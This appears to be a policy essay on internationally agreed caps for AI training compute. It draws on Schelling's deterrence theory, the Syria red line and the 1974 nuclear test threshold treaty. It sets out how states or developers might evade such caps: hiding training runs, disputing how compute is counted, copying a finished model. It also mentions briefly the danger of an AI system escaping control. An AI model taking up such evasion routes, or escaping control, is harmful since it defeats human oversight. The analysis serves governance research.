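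Post-training has changed faster than some specialists expected. In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected it to keep improving models but thought it unlikely to raise a model to the level of one pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. They suggested that regulators might set thresholds about ten times lower as a safety buffer. DeepSeek then used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training for reasoning. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, estimate that fine-tuning Meta's large Llama 3.1 405B model took only about 1% as much compute as pretraining it. They admit they would probably not have foreseen the shift a year earlier.

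Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 also do much of their computation after training, when they answer questions. A training cap doesn't cover that computation. A developer whose model is already at the limit could still get better answers by running it longer on each problem.

The count also depends on the boundary between training and use. The program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, the search behind each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from the move took about 10^11. Counting only the learning as training would leave out the search, which took about 540 times as much compute. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the search depended on the model's state at that moment. But they would exclude the compute used to generate a standard dataset that other projects could reuse. A developer that used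 one AI model to write training material for another would therefore have an incentive to call the result a standard dataset.

Even for an ordinary run, there are two ways to calculate the total. The hardware method multiplies chips, speed and time, as in the formula near the beginning. The other method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training examples

For a language model, each training example is a token, which is a word or part of a word. The computer performs about two operations per parameter to predict each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the approximation is good.

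The two methods agree less closely with each other. For 23 models whose developers had published enough information, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They consider this tolerable because regulators set thresholds a factor of ten apart, and they propose using the geometric mean of the two. That seems reasonable for a reporting duty, but a cap would give developers a reason to train right up to it. If one method put a run at 9 × 10^23 FLOP and the other at 1.26 × 10^24, the geometric mean would be about 1.06 × 10^24, just over a 10^24 cap.

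Nobody can derive the right number from theory either. Scaling laws predict how a model's errors in guessing the next word fall as pretraining compute rises. But MIRI points out that these laws assume fixed algorithms and data, and that nobody knows what level of error corresponds to a dangerous ability. A convention, such as driving on the left, can work without being correct. But nobody thinks driving on the right is inherently safer, whereas a state that wanted a different compute cap would always have a technical argument for one.

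### How quickly would a cap lose its meaning?

By MIRI's figure, the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. That figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the requirement halves roughly every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval is about five to 14 months, which is equivalent to a yearly fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. MIRI thinks the recent pace is faster, so a sixfold yearly fall is also worth considering.

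If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, after t years a run of 10^24 FLOP can do what a run of r^t × 10^24 FLOP did at the start. After two years, r^t is 9 if the requirement falls threefold each year and 36 if it falls sixfold. To hold capability constant, a cap would have to fall by the same factor. The table shows the required caps and how long 16 H100s would take to reach each one at MIRI's assumed speed.

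| Time since agreement | Cap needed at threefold a year | Time on 16 H100s | Cap needed at sixfold a year | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^24 | 730 days | 10^24 | 730 days |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^23 | 243 days | 1.7 × 10^23 | 122 days |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 2.8 × 10^22 | 20 days |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3 days |

MIRI already doubts that anyone could reliably monitor a cluster of 16 H100s. After two years of threefold drift, such a cluster could do in under three months what had taken it two years. After three years at the faster rate, the cap would be below 10^22, where hobbyists might start to cross it by accident. Lowering the cap can therefore preserve its meaning for only a few years before the rule becomes impossible to police.

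These rates apply when companies compete to improve their algorithms. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, argues that an agreement that stopped only the growth of compute would let algorithmic progress continue, often unpredictably, which is why MIRI's draft also restricts research. In declared runs, monitors would probably allow only algorithms that existed before the agreement. If this slowed algorithmic progress to, say, 20% a year, it would take more than 12 years to weaken a cap tenfold, compared with about two years at threefold a year and 15 months at sixfold. The stability of a cap therefore depends about as much on the research ban as on the number chosen. Scher concedes that the ban looks hard to verify and calls this one of the plan's weak points.

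A cap doesn't always have to fall as fast as compute requirements do. Heim and Koessler treat the pace of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast it should fall, because defences may improve and society may adapt. A model that could once break into many computer systems is less dangerous after their owners have patched them. This reasoning applies better to misuse by criminals than to a system that escapes control, the danger most supporters of a cap have in mind.

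### How could the line move?

The parties have to revise a cap to keep it meaningful, but each revision weakens the expectation that the cap will hold. Once they have accepted 10^24 FLOP and then 10^23, neither can defend the current number simply as the established limit. A state that wants to use more compute can ask why the next revision shouldn't raise the cap.

Keeping the number fixed protects the expectation best, but the limit gets looser each year even if no one asks for an exception. A fixed cap could still work if research controls held, or if negotiators set it so far below the danger level that years of drift would not matter. But they couldn't be sure they had set it low enough, because nobody knows the danger level.

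The parties could instead write a series of reductions into the original agreement, such as one power of ten every two years. Both sides would then have accepted each new limit in advance, and expectations could form around the timetable. This looks like the best compromise between prominence and meaning, at least for the first step or two. But the negotiators would have to guess the rate of drift in advance, and the difference between threefold and sixfold a year becomes a factor of four after two years. They would also need rules for existing models and for training runs that began under the old limit and finished under the new one. Erben and colleagues similarly note that lowering the European threshold might require a cut-off by date of development, so that regulators did not suddenly have to deal with old systems.

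A technical body could use newer evidence. For the European threshold, Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year, based on the number of models above the line, recent gains in capability and evidence about algorithmic efficiency. They also consider a threshold that moves automatically, for instance by staying at a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. That makes sense for a regulator that wants to examine the most advanced models each year, but much less for a cap, because a successful cap would stop the largest run from growing, and a violation would raise the limit for everyone else.

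Experience in the EU suggests that giving a body the power to revise a number doesn't ensure that the body will use it. The AI Act calls its figure an "initial threshold" and says it should change with the technology, in a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that in July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 FLOP because they thought the existing 10^25 would catch too many models that probably posed no systemic risk. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 at various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated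 regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to a change in April 2026. The text of July 2026 still had the old number.

This may be some evidence that fixed lines hold, since 10^25 stayed in place even though one institution could have changed it and influential governments wanted it to. Ordinary administrative delay may equally explain that. It is less encouraging that the pressure in Europe was to raise the threshold, because algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler had anticipated that, as algorithms improve, a given amount of compute would become more dangerous, but more small companies and universities could also build capable models and come within the rules. A technical body set up by rival states would face the same opposing demands to lower and raise the threshold, and each state would probably suspect the other's experts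 of serving national interests. The treaty could reduce the room for bargaining by letting the body move the line only by whole powers of ten, or only downwards.

Changing the cap would require every party to agree, so the existing cap would stand if talks failed. It would stand even if better algorithms meant that it no longer restrained anyone. A state with an advantage in algorithms would gain from that drift, and it could refuse to lower the cap or demand a concession elsewhere in return for its consent.

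### Lines that differ in kind

Negotiators might prohibit an activity instead of setting a number, for example by banning fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems would design, run and interpret the experiments that produce their successors without human direction. Such a ban is easy to state, and its rationale is obvious because it concerns the point at which people stop controlling AI development. It would also keep its meaning as algorithms became more efficient. The danger is conspicuous enough that some deterrence proposals treat this kind of research as a trigger for sabotage.

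Fully autonomous research would be much harder for a rival to detect. It would consist largely of running existing models and many smaller experiments, so from outside, the data centre would look like any other busy one. Inspectors would need access to a laboratory's records and staff to learn who had decided what. The word "fully" also brings back the problem of degree. If one employee approved a hundred AI-designed experiments every morning, the laboratory's government could say that a human was in charge. If the rule demanded real human direction, the parties would have to agree on how much was enough.

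The difference between training a model and running one may be easier to observe, because it can affect how engineers connect the chips. In a large training run, groups of chips must repeatedly exchange their adjustments to the model. Groups that only run a model exchange far less data. Scher describes a scheme that would divide chips into small groups, perhaps of 64, and severely limit the speed of the connections between groups. Inspectors could check the connections without knowing anything about the model. The scheme would still need numerical limits on group size and connection speed, and Scher leaves open whether better methods of training across slow connections would defeat it.

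The inference-only chips that Fithian and Holliday want would make the distinction even clearer. An inspector could examine the design and watch the factory instead of counting operations. But self-play and artificial data make training increasingly dependent on inference, which these chips would allow. A state could use them to generate games, solutions or text, then train a model on the results with unrestricted chips it had kept from before the agreement. The rule would therefore depend on finding most of the older chips, as a compute cap would.

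## How does crossing a sharp line turn into a crisis?

A state that promises to attack anyone who crosses a line has set up something close to a tripwire, whether negotiators draw that line in FLOP or around an activity such as autonomous research. Schelling did not think tripwires were dangerous in themselves. His example in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), was the Western garrison in Berlin. About 12,000 Allied soldiers, 7,000 of them American, held West Berlin, deep inside East Germany, with no hope of defeating the Soviet forces around them. But Schelling wrote that they could die in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not stop there, and he thought this made West Berlin one of the most impregnable outposts of modern times.

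The arrangement was fairly safe because Soviet leaders could see exactly where the line ran, knew that an attack would kill Americans, and could live without crossing it. They also had what Schelling called the "last clear chance" to avoid a war, since nothing would happen unless their own troops moved. A tripwire is much more dangerous if one side can't see it, doubts that crossing it will have consequences, or can't tolerate where it lies.

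### Chess with a die

In the next chapter of the book, Schelling changed the rules of chess to show how uncertainty creates the danger. He added an outcome called disaster, which is worse for both players than losing. It occurs as soon as one player's queen and the other's knight are both across the centre line. Competent players never reach it. If White's queen crosses first, Black keeps the knight on Black's side, because crossing would knowingly cause disaster. The game goes as it would if the rules forbade the knight to cross.

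Schelling then added a die. When both pieces are across the line, the referee rolls it after every move, and disaster follows only if a one comes up. A player may now cross on purpose, hoping the shared risk will frighten the other into retreating first. This tactic is called brinkmanship. The chance of getting through *n* rolls is (5/6)^n, which is about 48% after four rolls and 16% after ten, so the game can end in disaster although neither player chose it.

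A little algebra shows when it pays. Let p be the chance of disaster on each roll, q the chance that the rival will retreat if the roll is safe, and D the harm of disaster, on a scale where winning the confrontation is worth 1 and retreating is worth 0. A player who means to stay for one more roll and then retreat gains on average if

(1 − p) × q > p × D

With a six-sided die, q must therefore exceed D/5 for staying to be worthwhile. If disaster is three times as bad as winning is good, the player must be more than 60% sure that the rival will give way. If it is five times as bad, staying is never worthwhile. But if the risk is only one in 100, staying can be worthwhile even when disaster is 20 times as bad, provided the player sees slightly more than a 20% chance that the rival will retreat. States that would never knowingly choose a war can therefore still use brinkmanship when the risks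 are small. But small risks add up, and after 50 rolls at one in 100, the chance of having escaped disaster is only about 60%. Both sides may also stay in because each overestimates the chance that the other is about to leave.

Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) quantify the Cuban missile crisis with a model of this kind, and their results suggest that it came very close to the brink of nuclear war. They also explain that a threat should be no larger than it needs to be, because it can fail and have to be carried out, or the threatened action can happen by accident.

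The dice game assumes that a war can start without anyone deciding to start it. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, a scholarly discussion of this idea, points out how much of nuclear strategy depends on it and recalls the historian Marc Trachtenberg's warning about abstract theorising. The usual example of an inadvertent war is the First World War, but Trachtenberg has argued that governments in July 1914 understood the risks better than that account suggests. His criticism partly applies to compute too, because somebody would normally have to order an attack on a data centre. Chance would enter mostly through that person's mistaken beliefs about the rival's computers or intentions.

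### From deterring a run to stopping one

A compute line leaves several of these beliefs unsettled. Because outside estimates are so rough, a permitted run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP may look like a forbidden one of 1.5 × 10^24. Even a correct measurement doesn't show whether a breach was deliberate. And neither state knows how much the other would risk in a dispute over the limit. Schelling noticed the same problem in Berlin, where the boundary was precise but the West had committed itself only to some action in proportion to the provocation, and nobody could predict what would follow the first exchange.

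A rival state may also have very little time to respond. At MIRI's assumed speed, 100,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours. The developer can then copy the finished model to another site, after which destroying the original data centre no longer removes it. A state that fears the model therefore has a reason to strike before the developer reaches the line, based on a forecast.

Once a run has started, the threatening state's task is also harder. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep a rival from doing something, from compellence, which aims to make it act. A deterred government need only carry on as before, but a state that wants to compel a rival has to set a deadline, specify how much compliance is enough, and credibly promise to stop if the rival complies. After a suspected breach of a cap, the accuser would have to decide whether a pause is enough or the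 developer must delete the model, and the two sides would have to settle who looks for copies. If the accused government expects an attack whatever it does, it has a strong reason to finish the run quickly.

### Four faults in a line

In 2017 the political scientists Dan Altman and Nicholas Miller set out a theory of how states get round red lines and applied it to nuclear programmes. They argued that a line is vulnerable if it is arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete. Compute caps can have all four faults.

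| Fault | What a challenger can do | Nuclear example | Compute example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arbitrary** | Go slightly too far, when nothing but the line itself separates the two sides of it | Exceed a ceiling on centrifuges, such as those negotiated with Iran, by a few machines | Train with 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP under a cap of 10^24 |
| **Imprecise** | Dispute whether an act counts | Israel promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. Its ambassador suggested in 1968 that an untested, unannounced weapon would not count, while American officials thought possession was enough. | Leave post-training, or the search in self-play, out of the total |
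| **Unverifiable** | Cross in secret | Make and assemble bomb components in small workshops | Train a model in a hall of chips that supposedly only answers customers' questions |
| **Incomplete** | Reach the same goal by a permitted route | In the 1970s American pressure helped stop France from supplying Pakistan with a plutonium plant, and Pakistan enriched uranium instead. | Stay under the cap and rely on better algorithms, or run the finished model for longer |

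Fixing one fault in a limit can make another worse. An exact FLOP limit is more precise than a ban on "dangerous" training but more arbitrary. A ban on fully autonomous research is less arbitrary than a FLOP limit but harder to verify. Verification can remain difficult even decades after the event, and two scholarly lists compiled that much later differ on whether Argentina, Australia, Egypt and Taiwan pursued nuclear weapons or only explored the possibility.

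These faults don't always lead to confrontation, because a challenger may exploit one precisely to avoid a response. The crisis comes when the challenger believes, or can plausibly claim, that it has stayed within the rules, but its rival believes it has broken them. Each government can then regard the other as having broken the agreement.

The challenger's goals also matter. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that American policy on suspect nuclear programmes has relied too much on tangible indicators and paid too little attention to goals. Brodie makes a similar complaint about firebreaks. A government determined to build a dangerous AI system will search for whatever the cap leaves out, while one that wants better medical software may cross the same line with much less serious consequences.

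### Small steps and sudden ones

Salami tactics exploit an arbitrary line. Schelling joked that a child must have invented them. A child told to stay out of the water dips its feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and each step is too like the last to be worth a quarrel. A state can likewise test a commitment with a small intrusion. If its rival objects, the state says that the intrusion was accidental or unauthorised. If the rival doesn't object, the state treats the intrusion as a precedent and goes further.

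If a developer started with a run exactly at the cap and made each run 10% larger than the last, the eighth increase would take it past twice the cap and the 25th past ten times the cap. No single step would seem worth a war, but the rival's patience would be limited, and every unanswered step would encourage the developer to think the next one was safe. Schelling thought something like this had happened in Cuba, where the Soviet Union kept adding to its presence, apparently without realising that the United States would tolerate only so much.

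Salami tactics are well known but rare, at least in disputes over land. Altman's data since 1918 contain only a handful of cases in which one state repeatedly took small pieces of territory from another, including Germany's expansion in the 1930s and the disputes over the Spratly Islands. More often, a state that wants land takes it in one move and leaves the other side to decide whether to fight, which strategists call a fait accompli.

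Altman's *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017) counts 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli from 1918 to 2016, but only 13 public threats that made another state give up territory. Russia, for example, could have threatened to attack Ukraine unless it surrendered Crimea, but instead it occupied the peninsula, gambling that this would not start a war. The comparison leaves out concessions won by private threats, and a count of seizures can't show how many others a clear commitment prevented. Still, the ratio of nearly nine to one suggests that a state planning to cross a line is unlikely to announce it first and wait for an answer.

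Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), the book finds that since 1945 states have tended to seize small areas and then try to avoid war, but that many of the period's wars started because states miscalculated when doing this. In 1982, for instance, Argentina's military government took the Falkland Islands believing that Britain would not fight for them.

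When a state crosses a line, its government may not have initiated the move. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the material or ethnic value of land explains few territorial seizures. Often, they argue, members of the armed forces want to be seen taking territory because it helps their careers. An AI company might have similar reasons to exceed a compute cap, such as impressing investors or overtaking a competitor. Its government might dislike the breach but defend the company once a foreign power threatened it.

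Announcing a finished model would also be a fait accompli. It would be harder to reverse than a land seizure, because troops can withdraw from an island but nobody can be sure that every copy of a model has been deleted. This gives the state that wants the model more reason to train it in secret, and its rival more reason to attack before it is finished.

### The commitment trap and Syria

A government that has drawn a line may feel obliged to act even when the breach itself hardly matters. Schelling's explanation was that if the United States did not react in one place, the Soviet Union would stop believing that it would react in another. This was how the United States became committed to Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. American leaders might have preferred the Communists to have taken it in 1949, but by 1958 they thought they could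 not give it up under attack. They also couldn't cancel the commitment with a statement, since a commitment that could be cancelled so easily would have been worthless from the start.

A threat meant to prevent an act also makes the threatened response more likely if the act happens anyway, a problem the political scientist Scott Sagan has called the commitment trap. In October 1962 President John Kennedy announced that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere would bring a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. Less than six months earlier, his defence secretary had explained a policy of controlled and flexible response. Schelling thought the announcement itself must have raised the chance of all-out war after a single explosion, even one the Soviet leadership had not planned.

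Syria is the best-known recent case. In August 2012 President Barack Obama told reporters that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would cross his red line and change his calculus about intervening in the civil war. He did not say exactly how much would count or how he would respond. Reports of small attacks followed, and American officials took months to reach a firm conclusion about them. In June 2013 the White House said that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons on a small scale, and promised more support to the opposition.

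On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The American government put the number at 1,429, though other estimates were lower. Obama prepared to strike. Britain's House of Commons then voted against taking part, and on 31 August Obama said he had decided on military action but would first ask Congress to approve it. He seemed likely to lose the vote. On 9 September Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and within a week Russia and the United States had agreed on a plan. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and shipped out about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals by June 2014.

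Obama's critics say he damaged American credibility by not striking, and his defenders reply that the deal removed far more chemical weapons than bombing could have. Both may be right. The red line did not deter the attack, and it brought a reluctant president within days of entering the war. But the threat probably helped persuade Syria and Russia to accept disarmament, and Obama could take the offer because his response was not automatic.

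The deal was also incomplete. Syria did not have to surrender its chlorine, which has ordinary industrial uses, and international investigators later held its forces responsible for chlorine attacks. They also blamed the government for a sarin attack in 2017, after which the United States bombed a Syrian airbase. To end a compute crisis in a similar way, the accused state would have to give up a model, and hidden copies would be harder for inspectors to find than tonnes of chemicals.

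### Do leaders pay for backing down?

In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon argued that leaders who make public threats and then retreat suffer politically at home. These "audience costs" make a public threat more believable than a private one. But if leaders on both sides make public threats, each may reach a point where retreat looks worse than war.

Survey experiments give this idea some support. In 2007 Michael Tomz asked Americans about an imaginary president responding to one country's invasion of another. Some read that the president had promised to stay out and did so. Others read that he had threatened to push the invaders back but did nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher in the second group, although the United States stayed out in both versions. Later experiments by Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger showed that part of this extra disapproval comes from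 people who dislike the threat itself, not the failure to carry it out.

Historians and political scientists who study real crises have found much less evidence of audience costs. Trachtenberg examined about a dozen confrontations between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs decided any of them. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard concluded in 2011 that leaders usually avoid threats that would leave them no way out, and that the public cares more about the substance of a policy than about consistency. Syria fits these findings better than it fits the simple theory, because Obama's main difficulty at home was that many Americans opposed the strikes, not that they insisted he keep his word.

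Historical evidence can't completely settle the matter for a compute cap. If leaders avoid unambiguous threats because they fear the damage from abandoning them, we will seldom see that damage in past crises. A leader would find it harder to evade a number published in a treaty than an improvised remark at a press conference. But governments can publish a limit without publicly promising to attack, and that promise would expose a leader most.

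### The danger of not knowing where the line is

Vagueness can also lead to war. In early 1950 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson described a defence perimeter that excluded South Korea, although he mentioned other obligations that might cover it. North Korea invaded in June, and the United States entered the war. Schelling thought the Communist governments may have misread the American position, but he knew of no decisive evidence that the speech had influenced them.

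A few months later, China tried to warn the Americans that it would fight if they occupied all of North Korea, but they in turn failed to understand or believe the warning. American forces advanced towards the Yalu in a badly exposed position, and China attacked. Schelling suggested that if Chinese troops had entered openly and early, the United Nations command might have been content to stop short of the border. China chose surprise, which gave it a military advantage but no chance to deter the advance.

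A vague commitment can sometimes help a government avoid a fight. When East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, the Western powers could interpret their duties to the whole city narrowly and leave the wall standing, though this embarrassed them somewhat. But Soviet leaders had probably expected this, so the vagueness may have encouraged them to allow the wall. Schelling also thought a reputation for occasionally reacting unnecessarily might help, because rivals might then probe less. But each unnecessary reaction would add another roll of the die in his chess game, and so another chance of disaster.

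A rule against "dangerously large" AI training runs would leave a government guessing which of its data centres might provoke an attack, and companies could build for years before discovering that they had already passed a rival's limit. A published cap removes that uncertainty, but governments may still not know whether anyone has exceeded it.

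## What did the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests show about numerical lines?

For 14 years the United States and the Soviet Union observed a published limit on nuclear tests, though they disagreed about whether the Soviet Union was exceeding it. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It banned underground weapon tests with a yield, or energy release, above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. Like training compute, yield varies continuously, and there is no natural break at 150 kilotons. Each government also had to estimate the other's yields from far away.

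### How the leaders reached 150

The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev writes in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the two delegations left the limit blank in the draft treaty for Nixon and Brezhnev to fill in at their summit. The head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviet side could reply, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger heard from Washington that Defence Secretary James Schlesinger would not go below 150, so Kissinger raised the American offer overnight.

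This account comes from van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, a history sharply critical of the Reagan administration. They think 150 kilotons was chosen mainly because it would hardly affect the American weapons programme. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage in very large tests, which the United States could no longer hold in Nevada because they damaged buildings in Las Vegas. All three proposed limits were fairly round numbers, so bargaining inside the American government probably mattered more than how much each number stood out.

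Both countries could test larger weapons until the limit took effect on 31 March 1976. The director of Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, later testified that the United States had used the time to collect enough data for several new warheads. He assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the 150-kiloton limit to individual explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the negotiations, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Kissinger that below the threshold "it is free".

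### Estimating yield from another continent

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, and seismic stations thousands of kilometres away can record them. Analysts first calculate a magnitude from the P waves, which usually arrive first:

magnitude = log(A/T) + C

A is the size of the largest early wave, T is the time one cycle of that wave takes, and C corrects for distance. A second formula relates the magnitude to the yield, q, in kilotons:

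magnitude = a + b × log q + bias correction

Analysts work out a and b from explosions whose yield they know. The United States used its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, but the Soviet Union tested in very different rock. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by Congress's technical advisers, explains that hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the energy, while cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it strongly. An explosion of the same yield therefore produced a larger signal in Kazakhstan, and the Nevada formula overestimated its yield unless analysts corrected for the difference.

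American scientists had seen the problem in 1965, when they exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot in Alaska. The Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the actual yield. In 1977 the scientific panel advising the Air Force's monitors unanimously accepted that yield estimates for Soviet tests needed a correction. But van der Vink and Paine report that the panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure it did not underestimate Soviet yields.

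Because the scale is logarithmic, applying half the correction reduces the factor of overestimation only to its square root. If Kazakhstan had behaved exactly like the Longshot site, yields would still have been overestimated by a factor of √3.75, or about 1.94, and a lawful 150-kiloton test would have looked like 290 kilotons. The real difference between the sites may have been smaller. Still, the panel had chosen to risk false accusations to miss fewer violations.

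The Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission (1974) had suggested defining the limit as a seismic magnitude of 5.8, with a quota of five tests a year. That would have removed the second formula from the dispute. But a single magnitude for both countries would have let the United States explode larger bombs in Nevada than the Soviet Union could in Kazakhstan.

Even with the right correction, repeated measurements of identical explosions would vary at random. Seismologists express this with a factor of uncertainty. A factor of two means that the true yield has a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated the ranges for 150 kilotons:

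| Factor of uncertainty | Method | 95% range, kilotons | 50% range, kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | P waves alone, from outside the country | 75–300 | 118–191 |
| 1.5 | Several kinds of seismic wave combined | 100–225 | 130–173 |
| 1.3 | Combined methods at a calibrated site | 115–195 | 138–164 |

Combining methods reduces uncertainty because their random errors partly cancel. Three independent methods that each have a factor-of-two uncertainty give a combined factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. Calibration instead accounts for the site's rock. Analysts measure an explosion of known yield there to find out how strongly the rock transmits the waves.

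These errors can make a state that obeys the limit appear to have broken it. If the Soviet Union had tested 20 devices at exactly 150 kilotons, a monitoring system with a factor-of-two uncertainty would have had a 92% chance of measuring at least one at 225 kilotons or more, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. With a factor of 1.3 and the same assumptions, the chance would have been about 2%.

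Random error was much less useful to a state that wanted to cheat. A 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of registering as 150 kilotons or below, and was equally likely to register as more than 600. The chance that three such tests would all register within the limit was about one in 64,000. A state could cheat safely only if its rival consistently underestimated its tests and it knew by how much, but the American half-correction overestimated them.

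### One or two slight breaches a year

A separate problem was that bomb designers could not predict exactly how large an explosion would be. In October 1974 the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Stoessel, reached an oral understanding with Soviet officials that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. American officials came to call this understanding the "whoops" clause.

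The clause let both countries test right up to the limit without an occasional misjudgement violating the treaty. In 1976, Brent Scowcroft told officials in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that American tests would have design yields of up to the full 150 kilotons. He also told Stoessel not to commit the United States to any permissible size of breach, presumably because a stated margin would have become the new limit. The government would review each breach to check that it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limits.

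Fred Iklé (1976), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, had objected that the understanding was "too loose" and could make compliance hard to monitor. He had learned of it only two months earlier. He wanted much tighter criteria and a formal Soviet commitment to them, but Scowcroft kept the 1974 terms in his instructions.

Iklé was right that the clause was vague. It also covered only a government's misjudgment of its own bomb, not a rival's error in measuring the yield. If a Soviet test had released 145 kilotons but American instruments had measured 220, Soviet officials would have had no breach to explain, while American officials would have seen an excess too large to call slight. Most of the later argument was about measurement, so the clause did little to settle it.

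### The accusations and the replies

In April 1976, as soon as the limit applied, the Air Force began reporting Soviet yields well above it. President Jimmy Carter protested privately, and the Soviet government firmly rejected the claim. *U.S. Can't Tell If Russia Cheats on Test Ban*, a 1982 newspaper column by Jack Anderson, alleged that American scientists secretly changed their method for estimating yields in 1978, which in effect doubled the permitted size of an explosion. It added that intelligence experts suspected a leak when Soviet tests then doubled in size. A newspaper column is weak evidence, but the story shows how a secret counting rule can make even a correction look suspicious.

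Ronald Reagan made the accusation public in January 1984, as one of seven charges of Soviet noncompliance with arms agreements. According to the fact sheet (Reagan Library, 1984), the evidence was ambiguous and the government had been "unable to reach a definitive conclusion", but it judged that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". The administration repeated the charge in 1985 and 1987. Defence officials argued that tests of 300 to 450 kilotons would matter militarily because most Soviet intercontinental missiles by then carried warheads of around 500 kilotons.

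Seismologists replied that the estimates were too high. Sykes recalculated them in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (1987) and concluded that compliance had restrained Soviet warhead development. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. About as many American tests exceeded the limit when analysts measured them the same way. This pattern was consistent with both countries testing up to the limit and staying within it.

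Van der Vink directed that study, so his later article with Paine is not independent support for it. Stronger evidence came from the leader of Livermore's treaty verification programme, who told the Senate in February 1987 that his laboratory's statistics also indicated compliance. Livermore designed American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to defend the Soviet record. Soviet scientists later published the yields of many past explosions. For the four recent ones that a Norwegian station had recorded, the seismic readings agreed with the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. This is a small sample, and the comparison relies on yields that the Soviet Union itself reported.

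Part of the dispute was about who had to prove what. In June 1988 the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, William Burns, told Congress that the United States called Soviet violations likely because it could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. This reasoning treated a wide margin of error as evidence of a violation. The standard of proof had also changed. Officials under Nixon and Gerald Ford had accepted uncertainty of a factor of two because a single oversized test would bring little military advantage. The Reagan administration wanted a factor of 1.3, roughly what it expected from a new measuring system it favoured.

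### A dispute without a crisis

Neither government threatened force or renounced the limit. The Soviet Union answered the 1984 report with a diplomatic note accusing the United States of noncompliance too, according to a British minister's statement in Hansard (1984). In his report, Reagan promised that the United States would keep meeting its obligations. From August 1985 to February 1987 the Soviet Union stopped testing altogether and invited the United States to join it, but the administration declined. Experts from the two countries met several times, and formal negotiations on testing began in November 1987.

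The accusation may have done some damage to other arms agreements. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing the SALT agreements, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, though it stayed within the limits of SALT II until that November. His *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* (1987) gives a pattern of Soviet violations as the main reason. But it devotes far more space to a radar in Siberia and to missiles than to the size of nuclear tests, so the 150-kiloton dispute was probably a minor part of the decision.

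The disputed tests do not fully explain why the United States took so long to ratify the treaty. Carter withdrew it from the Senate because he wanted to negotiate a complete test ban instead. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the next two administrations feared ratification would bring a complete ban closer. They cite Frank Gaffney, who wrote in 1988, just after leaving a senior Pentagon post, that some officials welcomed time spent on irrelevant monitoring techniques because it delayed a ban. The delay in ratification also prolonged the technical argument, because the treaty provided for an exchange of data, including the yields of past tests, only after ratification. The two governments finally exchanged the data in June 1988.

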